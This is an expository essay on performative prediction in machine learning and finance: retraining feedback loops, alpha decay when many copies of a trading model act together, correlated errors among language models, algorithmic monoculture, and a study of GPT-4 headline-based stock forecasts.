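*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a navigation app that recommends a quick back road to everyone leaving a concert, which jams the road.

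Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a *distribution map*, D, which gives the data that arise after each possible model goes into use. If θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the distribution of data once people are using that model. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), scores the model on a data point z, with lower scores better. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

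PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The model's parameters affect both its loss on given data and the data it is tested on. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, on the data it induces, no other model has a lower loss, in which case retraining on those data returns the same model.

A stable model may not be optimal, and stability is easier to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can confirm stability from one model's data. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the different data each would produce.

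Retraining here means putting a model into use, collecting the resulting data, choosing the model with the lowest loss on those data, and repeating.

### The condition for retraining to settle

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers. The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. They measure the shift by the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness*, β, is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The *strong convexity*, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have as the parameters vary. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

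ε < γ/β

The original theorem's β also limits how fast the slope changes with the parameters. Later versions, such as the one in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), omit this limit.

To see why the condition works, take two models whose parameters are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ at any given point. At the parameters that minimize the first loss, the first slope is zero, so the second is at most εβ. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the second minimum is at most εβ/γ units away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, a gap of 16 shrinks to at most 1 after four rounds.

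Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle when the ratio is 1 or more. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can also fail to settle however low the sensitivity is. In their example, the loss is linear and the parameter can range from −1 to 1. The best choice is always at one end, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever. A risk-neutral trader would behave similarly, buying as much as possible whenever the edge was positive and shorting as much as possible whenever it was negative.

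They also tested retraining in a simulation based on data from 18,357 borrowers. A model predicted who would default, and applicants then adjusted three of their ten recorded traits, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants adjusted only a little, and diverged when they adjusted a lot. When the model took one small corrective step per round instead of retraining fully, every run had a sensitivity above the level at which the theory guarantees convergence, but the runs with lower sensitivity still converged.

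### Copies that retrain together

In the earlier trading model, N copies each trade $q million and leave an edge of a − bNq. Suppose all the copies retrain at the same moment, using the edge they saw in the latest round. They then behave as one model with a single parameter, q, and a single data point, the edge e. The loss is the profit with its sign reversed:

ℓ(e; q) = cq²/2 − qe

Raising q by 1 lowers the edge by bN, so ε = bN. The slope of the loss is cq − e. It changes by 1 when the edge changes by 1, so β = 1, and by c when q changes by 1, so γ = c. The condition for convergence becomes bN < c, which is the same as saying that the feedback strength is below 1:

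k = bN/c < 1

With the earlier values (a = 60, b = 0.1 and c = 1), retraining converges if there are fewer than ten copies. Retraining sets each copy's size equal to the most recently observed edge, so the next size is 60 − kq. The table starts at $60 million, the size that looked best in the backtest.

| Size of each copy ($ million) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Stable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
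| 5 copies (k = 0.5) | 60 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 10 copies (k = 1) | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 copies (k = 1.5) | 60 | −30 | 105 | −97.5 | 24 |

With five copies, the edge overshoots by less after each retraining and approaches 40. With ten, it alternates between 60 and 0. With fifteen, the copies buy so much at the start that the edge falls to −30, and the retrained model shorts the stocks it used to buy. That shorting raises the edge to 105, the next model buys $105 million, and the swings keep growing. Retraining would leave a position of exactly $24 million unchanged, but the swings move away from that size.

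Real funds have limits on their positions. If each of the fifteen copies had to stay between 0 and $60 million, they would alternate between those two sizes. Every second round, the strategy would look as if it had stopped working to anyone studying the latest data. In the other rounds, it would look as good as it did in the backtest.

### Stable but not optimal

With five copies, the first retraining sets the size at $30 million, which happens to be the most profitable for the group. But the edge at that size is 45, which makes $45 million look better, so the next retraining moves the size away from $30 million. The copies end up at $40 million each and earn $80,000 a month instead of $90,000.

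Retraining treats the most recently observed edge as fixed, so it settles at a/(c + bN), the size traders would choose if they ignored their own effect on prices. The performatively optimal size is a/(c + 2bN), which a single owner of all the copies would choose.

A stable model can even make perfect forecasts and still waste profit. The five copies expect an edge of 40 and get 40.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues give an upper limit on the distance between the stable and optimal models, 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the trading model L can be as high as 60, which makes the limit 60 for five copies. This limit rules nothing out, because the possible sizes run only from 0 to 60. The actual distance is 10.

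A developer could look for the optimum by experiment. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) proposes deploying slightly different models and measuring how the results change, without modeling how people respond. A company that controlled all five copies could change their sizes together and would arrive at $30 million. Users who each experimented alone would discover only their own effect on the price and arrive at $37.5 million.

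### The loss of half the edge

The edge at the stable point is a/(1 + k), so copying removes half of the original edge when k = 1. Copies that retrain together therefore fail to settle whenever they would lose more than half of the original edge at the stable point.

McLean and Pontiff's data give a rough estimate of k for published strategies. The average return fell from 40.2 basis points a month just before publication to 26.4 afterwards. If publication caused the whole drop, 1 + k = 40.2/26.4, so k is about 0.5.

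The broader range estimated earlier, in which copying caused 12 to 41 points of the 58-point fall, gives a k of about 0.3 to 1.0. At the upper end, strategies would have kept 83% of their return without copying but actually kept 42%, so 1 + k = 83/42. Published strategies may therefore have been below the limit, but not far below it. These figures are rough because investors who read the same paper do not trade identically or update their models on the same day.

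Returns were low in the third and fourth years after publication and partly recovered in the fifth. This looks a little like a strategy that overshot and then settled, but it may be noise.

### Slower retraining

Copies can avoid the swings by moving only part of the way to the size that retraining recommends. If they move a fraction η of the way, the next size is

(1 − η)q + η(a − bNq)/c

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable size by 1 − η(1 + k). The distance shrinks when this number is between −1 and 1, which requires

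η(1 + k) < 2

Full retraining means η = 1, so the copies converge only if k < 1, as before. Fifteen copies can converge if each retraining moves them less than 80% of the way to the newly estimated size. If they move halfway, their sizes are 60, 15, 26.25 and 23.4, approaching 24. If cheap computing raised the number of copies to 190, as in the earlier low-cost model example, k would be 19 and they would have to move less than a tenth of the way each time.

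The copies can get this benefit without coordinating. If a random half retrain fully each round and the rest keep their old size, the average size follows roughly the same path as if all the copies had moved halfway. Users who update on their own schedules therefore make the market steadier. A company that gives every customer each new model at the same time removes this protection.

Small steps work in the trading model at any feedback strength because more trading always lowers the edge. But as the steps become very small, the more general guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues requires ε to be below γ/(β + γ), which is stricter than the condition for full retraining. They were not sure whether this was a real difference or a weakness of their proof. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that when the outcome depends linearly on the prediction, small enough steps converge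 no matter how strongly the outcome moves against the prediction.

Hardt also studies a penalty on large predictions. In the trading model, a penalty of strength δ changes the next size to (60 − kq)/(1 + δ), so retraining converges when k is below 1 + δ. If δ equals k, retraining converges for any number of copies and settles at 60/(1 + 2k), the single owner's size. The penalty makes each copy act as if it bore the damage it does to the whole group.

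A user has no reason to accept the penalty voluntarily. If four copies trade $30 million each under the penalty and the fifth trades without it, the fifth earns more than the others. The company supplying the model would have to build the penalty in, and would need to know k to set it correctly.

### Stability when feedback is strong

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops the limit on feedback by changing what counts as stable. The developer can switch at random among several models, and this mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture brought about.

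They prove that any *no-regret* learning method produces a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. A method has no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss becomes almost as low as that of the best single choice in hindsight. The proof works because these methods already succeed against an opponent who sees each choice before setting the next loss, and a population that reacts to a model is no harder to handle than such an opponent.

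One no-regret method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the trading model, each copy sets its size to the average of every edge seen so far. If fifteen copies count the backtest's edge of 60 as one observation, their first four sizes are 60, 15, 22.5 and 23.4, again approaching 24. Each new round changes the average less than the last one did, so the method is a form of gradual retraining with shrinking steps.

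Mixtures matter more when a small change in the prediction can change the data abruptly. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so the real chance changes suddenly at the cutoff. In a simplified version from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 if it is higher. No single prediction is stable, and retraining on only the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes gives predictions that approach 0.5, and a mixture of them is very nearly stable.

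Farina and Perdomo's theorem also covers many separate owners, provided that every owner uses a no-regret method. An earlier result by Narang and colleagues required a combined measure of all the owners' feedback to stay below 1, which becomes harder as the number of owners grows. The newer theorem does not need that limit. For N identical traders, the measure equals k, so separate ownership does not help identical copies. They all see the same edge and choose the same size after one round, as a single model would.

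Their guarantee does not imply good performance, because it compares the mixture only with fixed models on the data that actually arose. They note that in the worst cases a stable solution has the *highest* possible performative risk. The standard no-regret methods also assume a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, but the loss of a large neural network is not convex.

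Reaching stability can also take a long time, because each round requires deploying another model. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that repeatedly cuts the range of possible models roughly in half. A simple version for the fifteen copies would start by trying $30 million. The edge is then 15, which is too low to justify that size, so the stable size must be smaller. At $15 million the edge is 37.5, so the stable size must be larger. Ten trials would narrow it to within about $60,000.

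The number of deployments needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the model, and Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee is practical for a rule with a few adjustable settings, but not for a neural network with a billion parameters.

They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives one stable model. This includes the borderline case of ten copies, where ordinary retraining alternates forever. When the ratio is clearly above 1, finding a single stable model can be computationally very hard, but it is easy in the trading model because that model has only one parameter.

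### Markets that respond slowly

In the basic theory, the world responds fully and at once to each new model, with no memory of earlier ones. Farina and Perdomo's work on online algorithms also covers populations that respond to the whole history of models. In a common version of this history dependence, from Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, the data move only part of the way to their new state in each round.

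In the trading model, a slow response of this kind has the same effect as slow retraining. If the edge moves a fraction η of the way to its new level each round, copies that retrain fully follow the same path as copies that retrain only a fraction η of the way in a market that responds at once. Fifteen copies would therefore settle if the edge moved halfway to its new level each round.

A pure delay has the opposite effect. If the measured edge reflects only the previous round's trades, the copies keep correcting for an error they have already fixed. Fifteen copies would then have to move less than 67% of the way each time, instead of less than 80%.

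### Learning the strength of the feedback

A developer who knew k could avoid most of these problems, but an ordinary backtest cannot measure it. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026), which applies performative prediction to markets, proves this for a simple case where a return is the sum of a predictable part, an effect of the algorithm's own trades, and noise. If the algorithm did not trade in the past, a strong effect and no effect produce exactly the same history, so more years of the same data do not help.

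Schmitt also shows that copying can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the true edge is 60, one model forecasts 60, and a more cautious model forecasts 15. The first model looks perfect on past data. If traders act on the forecasts with a feedback strength of 1, the first model's forecast reduces the edge to zero, an error of 60. The cautious model's forecast leaves an edge of 45, an error of 30. In this example, the cautious model is more accurate whenever the feedback strength is above 0.6. The best forecast at a strength of 1 is 30, which is also the stable point for ten copies.

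To measure the feedback, a firm has to vary its trades. Schmitt proves that a firm can estimate a linear effect by ordinary regression if it changes the size of its trades at random. Hardt finds a shortcut that uses retraining itself, in which the ratio between two successive changes in the model gives the feedback strength, k. With five copies, the trade size falls by 30 and then rises by 15, so k is 0.5. With fifteen, it falls by 90 and then rises by 135, so k is 1.5. The method works even when retraining is diverging, and the developer can then set the trade size directly to its stable value.

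The shortcut requires an accurate measurement of the edge in each round, which is rarely possible from returns. With returns as noisy as a typical predictor's, a trader would need about 360 years of monthly data at each size to be reasonably sure that an edge of 45 was larger than an edge of 30. A firm can measure the immediate price impact of its own orders much faster, but k also depends on the number of copies, which a model's supplier may know but its users usually do not.

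### Where markets break the assumptions

Schmitt cites evidence suggesting that price impact grows with the square root of the amount traded. If so, the first small trades have a very large effect per dollar, no finite ε describes the market, and the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not apply.

If $600 million of trading still removes the whole 60 basis points, full retraining that starts near the stable point settles as long as that point leaves at least a third of the original edge, rather than half. This raises the limit from ten copies to about thirteen. With fifteen copies, the swings no longer grow without end, but each copy alternates between buying about $124 million and shorting about $46 million. The half-edge rule therefore depends on the shape of price impact, but retraining together remains a danger.

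The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That assumption can fail in a market because profits attract imitators. Five copies of a model might settle into a stable pattern, but if their profits attract seven more, the twelve together might start to swing back and forth. The companies and the economy also change.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for outside changes by assuming that only part of the data responds to the model. This loosens the condition for retraining to converge. If 40% of the data came from a source that the copies could not affect, fifteen copies would have an effective feedback strength of 0.9, and retraining would converge as long as that source stayed the same. When the source drifts, the stable model drifts with it, and retraining is always slightly behind. Lee and Zrnic find that retraining on the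 latest data works well when the drift is slow and poorly when it is unpredictable.

Extreme returns are another problem, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that very large data points are extremely rare when they extend their theorem to limited samples. The losses of August 2007 are a reason to doubt this assumption for markets. The required sample size also grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data.

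Forced selling violates the assumption that responses are smooth. If a fund is at its lender's limit, a slight increase in its position can set off forced sales. Farina and Perdomo's results allow for such jumps, but they describe average losses over many rounds, and a low average doesn't help a fund that goes bankrupt after only a few.

Some models also have access to only part of the data they create. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining on those cases alone can lead as far from the stable model as the range of possible models allows. They reduce the problem by assuming nearly the worst about the missing outcomes, and in a simulated lending test this worked almost as well as having full information. Stock traders have less of this problem because they can see the prices of stocks they don't own, though they learn what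 it costs to trade a stock mainly by trading it.

Feedback in markets does not always reduce the edge. *Performative Market Making* (2025) studies prices that move toward the values given by commonly used models, so a widely used model can partly make its own values correct, much as momentum buying strengthens its own signal. In Hardt's equations, positive feedback of 0.5 would make the stable prediction twice as large as the original signal, while negative feedback of the same strength would make it two-thirds as large. With positive feedback, past returns would make a strategy look better as more people copied it, and retraining on those returns would lead every copy to buy more.

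## How alike the actions of different models are

The copies described so far run the same policy, but funds can also crowd one another with software from different companies. *Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) describes two funds with very different models. One uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and the other combines several models into one. If both systems use similar prices and company filings and aim for similar results, both may buy the same assets after good news and sell them after losses, moving prices as if the funds ran the same program.

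### Why separately built models act alike

Different models act alike partly because they share data. Developers train language models on much of the same public text, and funds buy many of the same price histories and company accounts. If a widely used database wrongly lists a company's debt as zero, every model that relies on it will overrate the company.

Models may also share a base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further for a particular job. Two trading products built on the same base model may inherit its mistakes. Shared objectives also make models act alike. Two models trained to maximize next month's return will both ignore a stock that should recover in two years, even if they learned from different data.

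In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one of their two question sets, answered by 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was about 8 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 7 points higher for pairs from the same company.

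Known links between models don't explain all of the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the other set, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for shared companies and designs.

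### What shared errors do to a crowd

Unrelated mistakes partly cancel, like the offsetting trades described earlier. Suppose N models each make an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The average of the N errors then has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

To get this, add the N variances, each σ², to the N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ², and divide the total by N².

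With ten models and unrelated errors, the variance of the average error is 0.1σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is (0.6 + 0.04)σ², or 0.64σ², so the ten models are as good as 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more models would hardly help, because the variance cannot fall below 0.6σ².

In a market, the part of the error that models share pushes prices the wrong way. Suppose each of ten funds typically trades $10 million too much or too little of a stock because of its model's errors. If the errors are unrelated, the combined error is typically about $32 million. With a correlation of 0.6 it is $80 million, and with identical models it is $100 million.

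More accurate models also tend to trade more alike, even when their errors are unrelated, because they share the true signal, as in Meng and Chen's model. If the signal and the errors have equal variance, two models' forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 when the errors are unrelated, and 0.8 when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the error variance falls to a quarter of the signal's, those correlations rise to 0.8 and 0.92.

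### How often language models make the same errors

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some language models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 openly available models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for the same model. By the formula above, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent answers, and 30 from one model are worth about 1.1.

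Making the answers more random changed the error of a group's average by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the error they had in common almost unchanged. A fund that has several copies of a model discuss each trade may therefore get agreement without much more accuracy.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models at choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation estimate is imprecise (95% range 0.42 to 0.68) because the models made few errors.

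Choosing models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for the three from Google. But the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. An investor who wants an independent opinion might get one from a weaker model, though it would be less accurate.

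Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found that the provider mattered little. Among 15 models answering a broad mix of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all the models failed the same 17. That was about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models implied. Averages over pairs can therefore understate how likely all models are to be wrong together.

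Forecasting is closer to investing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

Part of that 0.77 comes from Spiro's measure of error, which is the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from different sources. The human figure comes from a separate study, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. None of these four studies measured trades.

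### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A *monoculture* is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models. This is clearly dangerous if the shared model suddenly fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can also do harm when the model works normally and is more accurate than the alternative.

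In their main example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each such mistake halves the probability for a human, the human puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. If each mistake multiplies the probability by 0.46 for the algorithm, it does so 60% of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

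| | Firm 1's hire | Firm 2's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | $124,100 | $124,100 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $122,900 |
| Both use the algorithm | $123,600 | $123,600 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If firm 2 uses its own evaluator, firm 1 gains $3,600 by switching to the algorithm. Once firm 1 has switched, firm 2 gains $700 by switching too. But both firms end up $500 worse off than if neither had switched.

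This happens because the second firm loses an independent opinion. When both firms use the algorithm, the second often has to hire the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm will hire that person, whereas a separate evaluator might have noticed the mistake.

The loss in this example is only 0.4%, and the losses in the paper's examples are also small. In one with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the total value falls by about 4%. With some kinds of ranking error, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

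*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage in a more general version of the model. When each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the hires is at least half what the best combination of choices would achieve. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

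Kim and colleagues ran a similar test with real résumés and human ratings of how well each applicant suited the job. Among the markets where firms used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. They did best with the latest models from five companies. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

The hiring example differs from alpha decay because the candidates' value does not change as more firms use the algorithm. The firms lose the benefit of making independent mistakes, while traders who copy a strategy also earn less when it is right.

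### Mixed models in a simulated market

Agents running on one model can place most of the orders in a market even when other agents run on different models. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 trading agents in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*. Five agents ran on Llama, five on Qwen and five on Mistral, all small open-weight language models. The agents could buy, sell or do nothing, and they saw company news but not one another's reasoning.

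In one experiment, the agents learned that a company was laying off workers. In some markets they received only the facts, and in others they also received an explanation. With the explanation, Mistral agents traded on 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Over the 30 simulated markets, the balance of orders shifted from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

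In another experiment, a company was issuing new shares. Qwen agents' share of orders was 48 percentage points higher with the original wording than with a plain factual version, and Llama agents' share was 61 points lower. These changes offset each other, so the balance between purchases and sales changed by only three orders this time. A large change in which models trade may therefore have little effect on prices.

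Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a larger, preregistered test with six new events. Every version of an event stated the same facts, but some added one favorable and one unfavorable comment. The comments shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one kind of model to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with new wording. The same kinds of model gained and lost under both wordings in only three of the six events, so it would be hard to predict which model will dominate after a piece of news.

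After the share-issue news, models in all-Mistral markets only bought, and models in all-Qwen markets only sold, but trading was entirely one-sided in just four of 30 mixed markets. Mixing models therefore helped prevent one-sided trading, though less reliably than the number of models would suggest.

These experiments are good evidence that wording can change who trades, but only for three small models in an artificial market. The added comments also made the news longer, which may have caused part of the effect. In the first two experiments, a large supply of standing orders kept prices almost fixed. The tests did not measure whether any strategy became less profitable.

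### Charging for the common trade

Benhamou and colleagues study what happens when different models choose the same trade. Their setup resembles the earlier model in which copies account for their own price impact. In their example with ten traders, each takes a position of 0.476 units, while 0.333 would be best for the group, so the combined position is 43% too large.

One proposal is to charge each trader for the price impact that their trades have on others with the same position. The charge would be zero for a trade that nobody else held, so it would not discourage original ideas. Whoever set the charge would have to know what every trader held.

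Since investors do not have that information, Benhamou and colleagues tried a substitute based on public prices. Their first strategy held the three of ten exchange-traded funds with the strongest momentum each week. A second version lowered the score of any fund whose price had moved closely with the main pattern common to all ten. Both versions paid trading costs of 10 basis points per dollar traded.

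Between January 2012 and July 2026, the change reduced the strategy's largest fall from a previous peak from 23.6% to 14.1%, while its Sharpe ratio stayed at about 0.67. Some of the improvement came from taking less risk, because the original strategy's largest fall would have been 19.9% if it had been scaled to the same volatility.

The 95% range for the improvement runs from 3.3 points worse to 18.4 points better, so the improvement could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the largest fall as their main measure after they began developing the method. Even if the improvement is real, it is not evidence of crowding by AI, because prices of different funds can move together for many other reasons. The paper makes a good case that different models can make the same trade, but it does not measure how often they do.

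### How far one provider can move its users

A provider that supplies many users can change what they all do with one update. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this influence. For each update the provider could release, take the average change it would cause in people's data or behaviour. The provider's *performative power* is the largest of these averages:

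P = largest value, over possible updates f, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over people u

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what that person's data would be after update f, and dist measures the difference.

Suppose a company supplies a trading model to 100 funds, and the company's most influential update would make half of them each buy $4 million more of a stock. The company's performative power over its customers averages $2 million per fund. If the population also includes 900 other funds that would not react, the average is $0.2 million.

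A provider with little performative power can do almost as well by training on past data as by planning for its own effect on people's behaviour. A provider with a lot of it may gain by steering people toward behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In the paper's model of competing firms, a monopoly can have considerable power, but two firms with interchangeable services may have none, because users can switch.

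Copying can be harmful even when each provider has low performative power, because performative power measures how much one provider could reduce the decay, not how much decay there is. In the earlier trading example, ten responsive copies reduce the edge from 60 basis points to 30. A company that controls all ten can restore the 30 lost basis points by withdrawing its model, but if ten companies control one copy each, any one of them can restore only 3 by withdrawing alone.

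### When several providers learn at once

Performative prediction originally had one learner, whose model changed the data it learned from. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) covers several learners, each with data that depend on every learner's model. For example, several map apps predict travel times, drivers choose routes based on those predictions, and the resulting traffic becomes new data for all the apps.

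Narang and colleagues distinguish two situations in which learners have no reason to change. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no learner could do better by changing its model, even accounting for how the change would affect its data. In the earlier example with five copies, the performatively stable equilibrium is at $40 million each and the Nash equilibrium is at $37.5 million each.

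Retraining leads to the stable equilibrium if the learners' combined feedback is weak enough. In the notation used earlier for one learner, with a sensitivity εᵢ and smoothness βᵢ for each learner and a common curvature γ, the condition is:

√(sum of (εᵢβᵢ/γ)² over all learners) < 1

If N identical traders each change by one unit, the edge moves by bN and the change counts as a distance of √N, so each sensitivity is b√N. With β = 1 and γ = c, the left side becomes bN/c, which is the feedback strength k.

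Traders who are only partly alike affect one another less. Let r be the overlap between two funds' trades, where 1 means the same trades in the same proportions and 0 means unrelated trades. A dollar traded by another fund then reduces a fund's edge by r times as much as a dollar of its own. If all the funds are the same size, the feedback strength becomes

k = b(1 + (N − 1)r)/c

Fifteen funds with an overlap of 0.5 have a feedback strength k of 0.8, compared with 1.5 for identical copies. Because k is below 1, they can settle even if they all retrain fully at the same time. The no-regret methods that Farina and Perdomo study do not need k to be below 1, but a lower overlap would still leave every fund with more edge.

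### Which measure best predicts decay

The formula suggests that decay depends on how much money follows a strategy and how similar the trades are. The number of users is a poor guide without the overlap. The table applies the earlier values (a = 60, b = 0.1 and c = 1) to three groups of funds:

| Funds | Overlap between trades | Equivalent number of identical copies | Remaining edge (basis points) |
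|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 38 |

A hundred funds that trade quite differently use up less of one another's edge than ten that trade almost alike. If all the funds run the same policy, the overlap is 1, and the number of users becomes a good measure again, as long as they trade similar amounts.

The number of providers is probably the weakest of the three measures. Leading models from different companies shared almost as many errors as models from the same company, and in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets, one kind of model could suddenly supply most of the orders. A provider count is more useful for working out who could limit the damage.

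Evidence from real markets gives some support for measuring similarity. Comomentum, a measure of unusual similarity in stock price movements, predicted lower momentum returns. The number of similar strategies launched in a year did not predict average decay in commercial products. These studies covered different strategies, so the comparison is weak. Nobody seems to have tested all three measures on the same set of AI-run funds.

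Such a test would need each fund's orders, including their size and timing. A list of the models funds have installed would not be enough, because a model affects prices only through the trades it produces. Researchers should also measure overlap on days of major news or heavy losses, since funds that trade differently in a normal month may still all sell at once.

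## Tests with language models in stock trading

A language model whose developer has stopped updating it is useful for studying decay, because the model cannot get worse. If its stock picks from the same kind of news earn less over the years, something other than the model must have changed. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, found a steep fall of this kind, but it is much less clear that copying caused it.

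### A fixed model that reads headlines

The October 2025 version of the study covers about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and judge whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. They used a single version of GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, and set it to always give its most likely answer.

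GPT-4 could do more than count the positive words in a headline. When the health insurer Cigna gave up trying to buy Humana, a commercial news-scoring service rated the headline as good for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

The strategy bought stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news. If the news came out overnight, the simulated investor traded at the market open and exited at the close. Prices had already jumped by the open, usually in the direction GPT-4 predicted. They then tended to drift a little further the same way, and the strategy earned 34 basis points a day from this drift before costs. Shorting stocks with bad news produced 26 of the 34, and the drift was much stronger for small companies.

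Few investors could have kept that profit. The strategy replaces nearly all its long and short positions every day, so a cost of 10 basis points for buying and later selling a stock would reduce the profit by about 19 of the 34 basis points. At a cost of 20 basis points, the strategy loses money.

The annual Sharpe ratio, before costs, fell in every period:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
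| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

The Sharpe ratio for the whole period was 2.97. If volatility was steady, the ratio of 1.22 in early 2024 corresponds to a return of about 14 basis points a day, which is less than the 19 that trading would cost at 10 basis points per round trip. Returns on published anomalies also fell to about the point where they no longer covered trading costs.

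### Why the decline is only suggestive

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the fall with a model in which the market price is an average of investors' opinions, weighted toward the better informed. When slower investors start using a good language model, their opinions move closer to its assessment, and so does the price. This leaves less profit for anyone trading on the difference between the price and that assessment.

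GPT-4 stayed the same during the test, so a bad update cannot explain the decline. All the headlines came after its training data ended, so that data should not have included what happened next.

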